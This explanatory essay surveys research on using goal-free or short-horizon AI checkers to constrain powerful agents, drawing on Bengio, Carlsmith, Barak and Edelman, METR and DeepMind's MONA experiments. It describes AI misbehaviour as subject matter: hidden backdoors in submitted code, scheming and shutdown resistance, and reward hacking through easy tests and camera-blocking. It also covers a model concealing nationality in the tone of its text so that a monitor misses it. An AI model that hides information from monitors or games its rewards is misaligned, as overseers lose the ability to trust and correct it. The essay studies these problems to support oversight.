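# Using non-agentic and short-horizon AI systems to constrain more powerful AI agents

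## What it means to constrain one AI system with another

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to bring about some outcome. An agent asked to repair a faulty program, for example, will open the files, change some lines, run the tests and try again until the tests pass. Much of the research on keeping agents safe concerns their goals. Another line of work leaves the goals alone and puts a second AI system, the checker, between the agent and the world. The checker examines the code that the first system, the overseen agent, has written, or the command it is about to run, and estimates whether it would cause harm. A person or a simple program then uses the estimate to let the action through or hold it back.

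A checker would have to be quite capable itself to detect what a very capable agent is really doing, and if it also pursued its own aims, its owners would have to guard against it too. Several researchers have therefore proposed checkers that either have no goals or have goals limited to the current task. This matters in practice because agents in 2026 write software and run commands on real machines with little supervision. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites mounting evidence of deception and self-preservation in AI systems, including some that change their behaviour when they detect a test and some that resist shutdown.

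The proposal has several sources. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguished AI systems with short-term goals from systems that plan long-term strategies. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on AI systems that feign good behaviour during training to gain power later, the philosopher Carlsmith asked how much safety work short-horizon systems could do. He returned to the subject in a series of essays, of which *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) bears most directly on checkers. The fullest design for a checker without goals comes from a group around the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues set out the research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and the 2026 paper gives a formal argument for it.

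### Agents, horizons and episodes

Agency comes in degrees. According to Bengio and colleagues (2025), it depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, other things being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and is rewarded in training only for accurate probabilities, does not. If its trainers gave cats double weight, however, the program would acquire a preference by this account. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three ingredients to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would eliminate most of the danger. This claim is conceptual and has no experimental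 support. It explains why they focus on removing goal-directedness, since a checker without intelligence would be of little use.

A system's horizon is how far into the future its training or motives push it to affect outcomes. Barak and Edelman illustrate the difference between short and long horizons with human jobs. Other people can judge an engineer's bridge design or software on its own merits, but nobody can judge a company head's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Horizon matters for safety because seizing and using power takes time. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith imagines an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but the ten minutes could run out first. He adds that the horizon a system would need to benefit from seizing power depends on how fast it can gain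 and use that power. A horizon that is safely short for a slow system may therefore be too long for a fast one.

An episode is the stretch of activity over which a system in training earns its reward, the score that the training process uses to adjust it. For a chess program the episode might be one game, and for a chatbot one conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns that the term is ambiguous. He uses "intuitive episode" for the unit that developers choose because it looks natural, and "incentivized episode" for the span over which training actually penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two often coincide, but not always, and only the details of the training show whether they do. The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the training itself. If training runs from the first of January to the first of July, no consequence that arrives more than six months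 after an action can have influenced the training.

The incentivized episode marks how far training pressure extends in time, but it does not determine what goal the system ends up with. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model could learn the goal of collecting coins within ten minutes or the goal of collecting them for all time, and the two goals might earn about the same score for much of training.

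### Having no goal and having a short one

"Non-agentic" and "myopic" mean different things, though writers on the subject sometimes conflate them. A non-agentic system answers questions or estimates probabilities without choosing its answers for their effects on the world. For example, on days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time, and she can achieve this without caring whether it rains.

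A myopic system, also called a short-horizon system, optimises only for the result of its current short task. It is like a code reviewer who is paid per review and doesn't care what happens to the program afterwards. He still has a goal, which is to earn the fee, so whether he looks for real faults or just makes his reviews look thorough depends on which the client pays for. Carlsmith goes further, arguing that an AI model that seeks only its reward on the current episode may still feign good behaviour, or even attempt to escape or take over, if that is how to get the reward, and that the risk grows with the length of the episode.

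A forecaster can be agentic even if it only answers questions. If training rewarded it for accuracy over many years, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025. It could do so through its answers, which people read and act on. Whether a system counts as non-agentic therefore depends on why it gives the answers it does, and their format is a poor guide.

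In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what agents will do, and what will follow from their actions, from making predictions in order to influence events. A checker has to do the first, because it can hardly recognise sabotage without some model of what a saboteur would want, much as a fraud investigator thinks through a fraud without committing one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They hope to secure this through consequence invariance, which means that training never selects a model for the real-world effects of its answers.

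None of these labels implies accuracy. A disinterested predictor can be wrong because it had too little data or computing time, and Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a sense that allows for mistakes. A myopic reviewer can also be wrong. But both kinds of checker are supposed to lack any reason to be wrong on purpose to serve a longer plan.

### Motives and options

Societies limit crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by fitting locks. Carlsmith uses this comparison to distinguish "motivation control", which shapes what an AI agent wants, from "option control", which shapes the choices available to it. Barak and Edelman treat punishment as a separate category between locks and upbringing, and they observe that research on losing control of AI has focused mostly on the equivalent of upbringing.

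Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who wonders whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. In his framework, she compares her best dishonest option with her best honest one. Her motives affect this comparison, which depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds breaking in, how much she dreads failure, and how content she is with her job as it stands. But it also depends on facts unrelated to her character, above all how well the company has secured the system. Her employer can change those facts even if it knows little about her motives.

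The same holds for an AI agent that might "go rogue", Carlsmith's term for seeking or keeping power in ways that nobody intended. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of option control. One makes good behaviour more attractive, for instance by offering an AI system something it wants in return for cooperation. The other, which he calls restricting rogue options, removes harmful actions or makes them less likely to succeed. Checkers belong to this second kind, which this report calls option restriction. Option restriction can be useful even when it is incomplete, because an agent that weighs its chances may not attempt a plan that will probably fail.

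An agent's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, and Carlsmith begins with limits on capability. Developers can measure what a model can do, predict what a planned model will be able to do, or try to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished one. They can limit capabilities only up to a point, because a system far better than people at every intellectual task would also be good at hacking.

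He divides the surroundings into oversight, which covers whatever exists to notice bad behaviour and respond to it, and hardening the environment, which covers everything else. In a prison, the guards are oversight and the bars are hardening. Close to the agent, hardening might mean giving it fewer tools and communication channels, protecting the files that contain the model, or passing parts of the job to weaker systems that people have more reason to trust. In the wider world, it includes better cybersecurity and biosecurity, and plans among governments for responding to an AI system that has escaped.

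A checker acts as a guard when it screens each change an agent submits, and it helps build the bars when it searches existing software for weaknesses that should be repaired before an agent finds them. Carlsmith considers the guard's work substantially easier, because a guard only has to recognise a bad act as it happens, whereas the builder has to anticipate every way out. He does not expect any form of option control to be sufficient on its own. He thinks it is most promising for systems that fall short of superintelligence, and that anyone who builds a full superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of motives.

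### A login program and a deletion command

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its website. Customers have asked to sign in with their email addresses, so the agent submits forty changed lines for the login program. Thirty-nine of the lines add this feature, and the other makes the program accept one particular password for every account.

That line is a backdoor, a deliberately hidden flaw in software that gives someone access or control under conditions they know. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised the possibility that an untrusted agent helping to design later AI systems might propose code with backdoors that people fail to detect. A careless programmer could also have left the same line behind after a test, and it would be just as dangerous. A checker can therefore flag it without deciding what anyone intended.

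In the second case, the agent looks after one of the company's servers. The disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes a command to delete a folder called "old backups". The deletion may be sensible, or it may destroy the only surviving copy of last year's customer records.

| | Login program | Deletion command |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker receives | The existing program, the forty changed lines and the original request | The command, the reason for it, a list of the folder's contents and a record of which files have copies elsewhere |
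| What the checker returns | A probability that the change opens access nobody asked for, with the suspect line and a reason | A probability that the command destroys data the company needs, with the files at stake |
| A miss | The hidden password goes into service | The only copy of the records disappears |
| A false alarm | A harmless change waits for a human reviewer | The disk stays full while somebody investigates |

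A miss is a harmful item that the checker passes, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. A checker that flagged everything would never miss, but it would stop the company's work.

In both cases the checker returns an estimate, and a separate component, the guardrail, uses the estimated risk to decide whether to let a proposed action or answer through. Banks do something similar when they decline a card payment that looks unlike the customer's usual spending. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 allows for vague instructions. "Don't delete anything important" has several reasonable readings, so their system would estimate the probability that a proposed command violates at least one of them and reject the command if that probability is too high. The version in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also takes into account how likely the harm would be if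 the system released nothing. This matters for the server because a full disk can bring the website down.

The company surely minds a miss more than a false alarm, and it could try to build that caution into the checker by making misses count extra in training. On the 2025 definition, that would give the checker a preference, like the photograph sorter whose trainers counted cats double. The 2026 design keeps the predictor neutral and puts the caution into a threshold in separate code that people can read and audit. The company can then lower the threshold for the payment server and raise it for a test machine without retraining anything.

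The two cases also require different evidence. A checker can find most of what it needs to judge the login change in the code, and the change can wait a day for a second opinion. The same deletion command can be harmless on one machine and ruinous on another, so the checker needs to know what the folder holds, and it has to decide before the command runs.

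## Why checking may not require long-term goals

The case for short-horizon checkers depends on two claims. The first is that a checker can predict distant outcomes without having goals about them. For example, before letting an agent delete a folder called "old backups", a checker only needs some idea of what the company will want from those files next year. The second is that people equipped with short-term AI systems could compete with an AI system that has long-term goals.

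### What loss of control would require

Barak and Edelman argued mainly for the claim about power. They assume that AI will one day far outperform people in many fields, but argue that even then people would lose control only if two hypotheses both held. One is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The other is that in several key domains only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful, so a company or country that used only short-term systems would fall far behind.

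The second hypothesis matters because a rogue AI would have to defeat the people of its own time, who would have short-term AI systems to help them. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If the human-led firm can compete, the second hypothesis is false.

Barak and Edelman define their terms fairly loosely. They say that a system has a goal if that goal is the simplest explanation of what the system has done so far. A goal is long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover, over long periods and among many other agents. Short-term systems can take actions as well as answer questions, and examples include systems that drive cars or trade on markets. A checker that blocks dangerous commands would easily count as short-term, but so would an agent with a month-long project,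 which is not myopic. Their conclusions about "short-term AI" therefore cover many systems that are riskier than a checker whose goals concern only its current review.

Barak and Edelman accept the first hypothesis for the sake of argument but dispute the second, mainly with claims about the limits of skill and about taking AI systems apart.

### Diminishing returns at long horizons

Barak and Edelman claim that superior information processing helps less and less as the horizon grows. In weather forecasting, for example, a large computer model does much better than simple rules for the next few days. Its advantage shrinks for later dates, and beyond some weeks it does hardly better than predicting the usual temperature for the date. They think that economies and political conflicts behave similarly, so an AI with brilliant ten-year plans would have little advantage over people with ordinary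 ones.

Barak and Edelman argue that raw processing power is not the key to leadership. If it were, they reason, leaders would come from the top thousandth of the population. They cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. Medical doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, heads of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6, yet the firm heads earned three times as much as the doctors. This evidence is weak because the scores only compare people with other people, who differ much less from each other than from the AI that Barak and Edelman assume. The examinations may also have missed much of what makes a good leader.

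Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, challenged the weather comparison in the discussion that followed the essay. She argued that weather keeps returning to an average, while wealth and technology have kept growing, so a planner could gain an advantage. Barak replied that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable trend and that the rest is noise in the long run, so a more complex model gains little. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that some processes are slower than others and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do today.

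Kosoy's point seems right for at least one kind of plan, the gradual accumulation of resources. A person who saves for retirement does not need to forecast the stock market of 2050. Likewise, an AI system that gathers money, computing power and access to other machines does not need to know exactly when it will use them. Diminishing returns are a strong argument against a scheme in which forty steps must all succeed, but a much weaker one against gradual accumulation.

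The claim also applies to checkers, though Barak and Edelman do not draw this conclusion. If nobody can foresee the effects of an action ten years ahead, a checker cannot either. This matters little when the harm is deliberate, because a saboteur cannot aim at effects it cannot foresee, but the checker will still miss distant accidents.

### Taking short-term parts from long-term systems

Barak and Edelman also claim that people may be able to take a powerful system with long-term goals and extract modules that have only short-term goals but are just as capable in the domains that matter. Engineers already reuse parts of trained neural networks for new purposes, and researchers have begun to work out what particular parts represent.

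The main example comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn. Some of its components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program with many hand-designed features, and a later version beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

This is weaker evidence than the claim needs. Reusing one program's ideas in another is different from extracting a working part of a trained network. Winning a chess game is also a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, so AlphaZero was not a long-term system in their sense. But building a checker depends only partly on the claim, because a company can train one separately instead of extracting it from the overseen agent. Extraction becomes important if training for long-term goals turns out to be the only way to produce the necessary skill.

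### Distant aims and immediate rewards

In his 2023 report, Carlsmith writes that much of the safety research people might give to AI systems does not seem to require long-term goals. A model could write research papers that people and other AI systems judge over fairly short periods. It could also suggest and run brief experiments, carry out short security tests, or look for bugs in a codebase. Carlsmith offers this as a first impression and leaves open whether people can score every such task well enough to train a model on it.

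Carlsmith grants that ordinary safety training may push models towards concern for the distant future. A company that trains a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years, which looks like that kind of concern. But for the safety research he has in mind, he thinks people could guard against distant harm in other ways, including by reasoning for themselves about where a model's proposals would lead. He adds that avoiding a bad outcome is often compatible with more possible futures than achieving a good one. For example, far more possible futures contain clean drinking water next year than contain a billion dollars for one particular company.

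Carlsmith's main example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI system can work out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change, but its only goal is the reward for the steps it is suggesting now. Suppose it proposes buying a struggling factory. The person studies the proposal and gives a high reward if it looks like a sound and lawful step towards the billion. A hidden scheme that would succeed only in March is worth nothing to the system in January, so its best strategy is to suggest a step that the person will recognise as good. If this works every time, the person becomes a billionaire with the help of a system that never had making money as a goal. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such a system as a succession of separate agents, each of which works only very briefly.

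The example works only if the person can recognise good steps, the system is too weak to seize control of its own reward, and the system cares about nothing beyond that reward. The last condition depends on how developers train the system.

A critic could say that superhuman long-term planning must have happened somewhere, and that this is what people fear. Carlsmith agrees that the system plans far ahead in a sense, but only in the form that the person rewards. The plans may be unethical if the person cannot tell ethical plans from unethical ones, and they will look good but not work if the person is easily impressed. Such plans would be a serious failure, but they would not be plans for an AI takeover.

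Immediate rewards are a good guide to the accuracy of a checker's reports of flaws, but a poor guide to the accuracy of its reports that code is clean. Suppose a company rewards its checker for each flaw that a programmer confirms. If the checker reports that one line of the login program accepts a fixed password for every account, the programmer can try the password and confirm the flaw within a minute. If it reports that all forty lines are clean, nobody can confirm that immediately, and the company may not discover a mistake until next year, if ever.

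### Predicting without wanting

A forecaster doesn't need to care whether it rains to predict rain, and the same is true of long-term predictions. An actuary can estimate the chance that a forty-year-old customer will die before seventy without having any stake in the outcome. The insurer has the long-term interest, and it uses her estimate to set a price.

The checker on the company's server could work in the same way. It might estimate a 20 per cent chance that tax inspectors will ask for last year's records within five years, and a 90 per cent chance that the folder holds the only copy. The company expresses its wish to keep the records by setting the threshold at which the guardrail stops a deletion. The checker has to predict what may happen over the next five years, but it doesn't need to prefer any outcome. Its training doesn't have to last five years either, because a developer can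 use old cases whose outcomes are already known.

If the combination of checker, guardrail and company steers events towards a distant goal, then the combination has a long-term goal, as critics of short-horizon systems sometimes point out. This does not undermine the case for short-horizon checkers, because the long-term goal belongs to the people. It would be a problem if the predictor itself came to prefer some outcomes, or if the people handed their part of the work to another AI system and stopped overseeing it.

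### Checking and solving

Carlsmith's example works only if a person can recognise a good step that she could not have thought of herself. Many problems are like this. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Barak and Edelman note that verifying an answer is easier than finding one, a consistent theme of theoretical computer science. They infer that even a very complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. Quantum mechanics took several scientific revolutions to discover, but undergraduates now learn it from textbooks.

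In these examples, the solver wants the verifier to succeed. The sudoku player hands over a full grid, and the textbook's author tries to be clear. An agent that has hidden a password in a login program has no reason to explain that line of code honestly and some reason to give a plausible excuse for it. Its checker may have to work without the explanation that makes verification easy.

A checker benefits much more from the gap between verifying and solving when it confirms a suspected flaw than when it declares a program safe. Once somebody has found a flaw, one working example is enough to prove it exists. There is generally no such short proof that a program has no flaws, so the checker has to consider everything the program might do or rely on a mathematical proof that covers every case.

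Some plans have no explanation that a verifier could inspect. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something measurable, for example by saying that selling a product at a loss would increase the company's market share. The chief executive chooses a long-term strategy that the owners would have to follow blindly because it has no compact explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies.

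A checker that met such a strategy could still refuse it, and the owners would lose whatever the strategy was worth. If Barak and Edelman are right about diminishing returns, the loss would be small, because the world is too unpredictable to reward plans with so many branches. If they are wrong, every refusal loses a lot of value, and competitors who trust their AI systems blindly will gain an advantage. Carlsmith lists this competitive pressure among the fair reasons for continued pessimism. Another is that somebody could fairly easily turn a capable short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.

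### Plans that people cannot check

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gives reasons to think that humans will be unable to check the plans that matter most. He argues that somebody must use a powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His placeholder example, which he does not recommend, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI models.

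People cannot do this today, so any plan that succeeded would rely on facts that the AI had worked out and people had not. People could not trace the plan's results from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky compares them to thirteenth-century engineers looking at drawings of an air conditioner. Even if the drawings are accurate, the engineers will not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they do not know. He argues that people could fully understand an AI's actions in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

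Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, though less than Yudkowsky does. He objects that a task people cannot do themselves does not necessarily require an AI with long-term goals, because people can recognise solutions they cannot produce. He also thinks nobody should assume a pivotal act is necessary.

The air conditioner example supports both sides. Medieval engineers could not have predicted its effect from the drawings, but they could have built one and felt the air coming out. Trials can make up for a lack of theory when they are small and reversible. Yudkowsky would answer that the first truly dangerous attempt leaves no chance for a second. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can divide the decisive tasks into steps they can test safely, and neither author offers more than examples. Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive for a single vast act in an unfamiliar domain,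 but much less so for the ordinary work of a software company, where engineers can try most changes on a test machine first.

A checker also has an easier job than the people in Yudkowsky's argument, because it does not have to certify that a plan will save the world and can withhold anything it cannot follow. Yudkowsky also objects to such caution, arguing that a system restricted to safe tasks will not stop a less careful developer from destroying the world six months later.

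That reply concerns how far one company's precautions reach, and it does not show that checking requires long-term goals. Barak and Edelman offer a partial answer. They suggest that people with short-term AI could formally verify far more software, which means proving mathematically that certain kinds of failure cannot happen. Secure software would resist human criminals as well as an escaped agent, whichever company built it. But it would not stop a reckless developer from building the agent, so anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger will find it inadequate. Yudkowsky also expects that sufficiently advanced AI systems would cooperate with one another against the people who set them to check each other.

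### Saying what "hacking" means

Kosoy raised a more practical difficulty. Suppose people are using short-term AI systems to fight a cyberwar against an AI with long-term goals. Even if every important move is a short-term problem, the people must still tell their systems what to achieve, and it is not obvious how to define "hack" or "prevent hacking" precisely enough for a system to optimise.

Barak answered that hacking is fairly well specified. Security specialists catalogue vulnerabilities, classify them and score their severity. Someone who claims to have found a new one can supply code that exploits it, and others can run the code to see whether it works.

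Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for the objection, but still maintained it. Specifying exactly what a large program should do would often take enormous effort. A proof about a program also depends on its assumptions, so a proof that assumes perfect hardware gives no protection against an attack on the hardware. Verification is even harder in other fields. For example, nobody knows how to verify that a set of measures against biological attack is foolproof. Barak responded that the argument did not depend on formal proofs. Attackers and defenders already race to find unknown flaws, and he expected them to continue doing so with AI on both sides, without the balance necessarily shifting.

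Barak's reply is convincing for attack. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so a short-term system that searches for ways in has a clear goal. Defence has no equally clear test of success, because a system that nobody has broken into may just not have faced a skilled enough attacker. A company can avoid part of this difficulty by giving its checker the attacker's task and repairing whatever the checker finds. That approach suits the login program but does little for the deletion command, where the hard part is specifying which files are important.

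### Longer tasks in 2026

When Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. This part of their account is out of date. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, credits the method with driving gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

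The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the doubling continued at this rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year in less than two years.

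The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under several assumptions and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

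METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measure expresses the difficulty of a task, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. Despite its name, the measure does not track how far ahead a system's goals reach. A system could do a week of human work in a day and have no goal beyond the result. The figures therefore don't directly support either of Barak and Edelman's hypotheses. If anything, they support the prediction that systems with short-term goals would be powerful, because METR's tasks resemble the bridge designs and pieces of software that people can judge on their own merits.

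METR's tasks don't test the claim about diminishing returns. Most of them are self-contained, whereas the claim concerns strategies that take years and depend on what many other people do. But people can no longer reassure themselves that AI agents lose their way after an hour, and that reassurance may have been part of the essay's appeal in 2022.

Results on everyday work are much more modest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At the same 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about sixteen minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Because these are for 80 per cent success, they are not directly comparable with METR's horizons for 50 per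 cent success.

Some of METR's newer tasks depend on judgement. In one of them, a checking task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Models also designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of these tests useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard. There are only a few such tasks, but they count against assuming that a system good at producing work can easily judge it. Models do best when a quick test can settle the answer, but a company most needs a checker for work that has no such test.

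Some large checking jobs can be split into short ones. METR does not count searching ten million words for a few items as a long task, because many people or copies of a model could divide the text between them. A search for passwords written into a large codebase can be divided the same way, with each copy reading one file. METR's typical long task is repairing a complex system where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Checking is more like this when an agent submits a week's worth of connected changes and the danger lies in how they fit together. The checker can still have no goal beyond its verdict. But if people cannot divide the review, the episode (the stretch of work that ends in a reward) gets longer, and Carlsmith's warning that risk grows with episode length applies to the checker too.

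## Training a system to care only about the current task

Developers can choose how far into the future an action's consequences count toward its reward in training, and they have fairly simple ways to keep that period short. It is much less certain that a system trained this way will have only short-term goals.

### Counting only the immediate reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it as well as for its own. If r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, training favours actions with a high expected value of

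r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, and a reward ten steps away for about 35 per cent. Setting γ to 0 leaves only r₀, which gives the myopic objective.

Suppose an agent builds a company's login program in two steps. It first writes tests and earns a reward from a reviewer who reads them. It then writes the program and earns a reward based on the share of tests the program passes. The reviewer slightly prefers thorough tests, but less thorough tests are easier to pass.

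| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Ordinary score of the first step (γ = 0.9) | Myopic score of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54 | 1.0 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.70 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, because the gain in the second step outweighs the loss in the first, while myopic training favours the thorough ones. With these rewards, the preference switches at γ = 0.5. If the reviewer could not tell the difference and gave both sets of tests 0.8, myopic training would favour neither, and the agent might still write easy tests.

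Myopic training also discourages useful preparation. For example, an agent could copy a folder of old backups to another machine before deleting the original. Copying the folder brings no immediate reward, so an agent trained only on immediate rewards would not learn to do it.

### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep the myopia and restore the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In this method, an overseer estimates how much each step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate immediately:

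reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Copying the backups now earns the agent a reward, because the overseer can see why a copy would be useful later. The agent can learn multi-step plans, but training encourages only steps that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a hand-written rule. Developers could also run a prediction market or commission a research project to judge important steps. But the approval must not depend on what happened after the agent acted, because training would then depend on later rewards again.

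Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. MONA is meant to prevent only hacks that need at least two steps working together, such as writing easy tests in order to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its current and later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones. The current rewards include the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current step.

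The Google DeepMind team compared ordinary and myopic training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In one setting, which resembled the login example, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Over ten training runs, ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high measured reward, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopic agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The starting point was artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement through training.

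In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty but scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of a Welsh applicant with an otherwise identical application. The myopic agent scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

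The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. The monitor therefore probably did not cause the concealment, although it failed to detect it.

The remaining setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The fully myopic agent did not learn this trick, while agents trained over longer horizons did. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the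 agent performed well without hacking.

MONA stopped working when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned. This rules out automating the overseer by running the rest of the task and basing approval on the result.

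### What myopia costs

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn a lower measured reward than an ordinary one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a Go move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would probably not have produced that move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. The researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and mostly detectable.

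MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. The researchers advise developers to make each step the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately. A checker's review of a small change may already be a single step, so myopic training does little to stop a checker from writing an impressive report after a superficial reading. Myopic training does remove the incentive to give a poor verdict in one review to make later reviews easier.

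Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked and extended the grid experiment. In DeepMind's released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath reran a simpler version but took these figures from the released files, so they are not an independent replication.

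Heath also replaced the perfect approval with the output of two small trained classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of a hack. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Most of the other attempts failed. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that can hardly do anything has little chance to hack, so the lack of hacking is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer, which is the only kind a real company could use.

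### Short-term training and the word "blah"

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that developers would train many powerful systems on short-term objectives anyway. Long horizons make learning difficult when the reward comes only at the end. If every step had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 60 per cent of attempts would get through ten steps, but fewer than 1 per cent would get through a hundred. Games are easier because a program can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is rarely possible in the real world.

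They also expected most of a system's basic abilities to come from training and not from experience on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about two million tokens a year, a token being a word or part of a word. A model might train on a trillion, which would take the worker about half a million years. (The essay gives five million, apparently a slip.)

Barak and Edelman then claim that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with, or causally related to, the training objective. Their example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next token in text written by people. If GPT-3 instead tried to maximise its total score over a long text of its own, it could write "blah" repeatedly. The first few would score badly because they are unexpected, but after about ten, another "blah" would be almost certain,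 and later predictions would score well. GPT-3 does not do this because its training rewarded it only for predicting each token of human text, not for making its own text predictable.

Barak and Edelman apply the same reasoning to an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. Such a system might accept a low score for one faulty test to earn high scores later. They consider this worry unfounded as long as training rewards each task separately. The MONA programming experiment supports them, but this hack appeared once training added the rewards together, even over only two steps. Their argument therefore depends on developers keeping the rewards separate.

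Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote to their essay that training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals. They think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system designed to care about the distant future.

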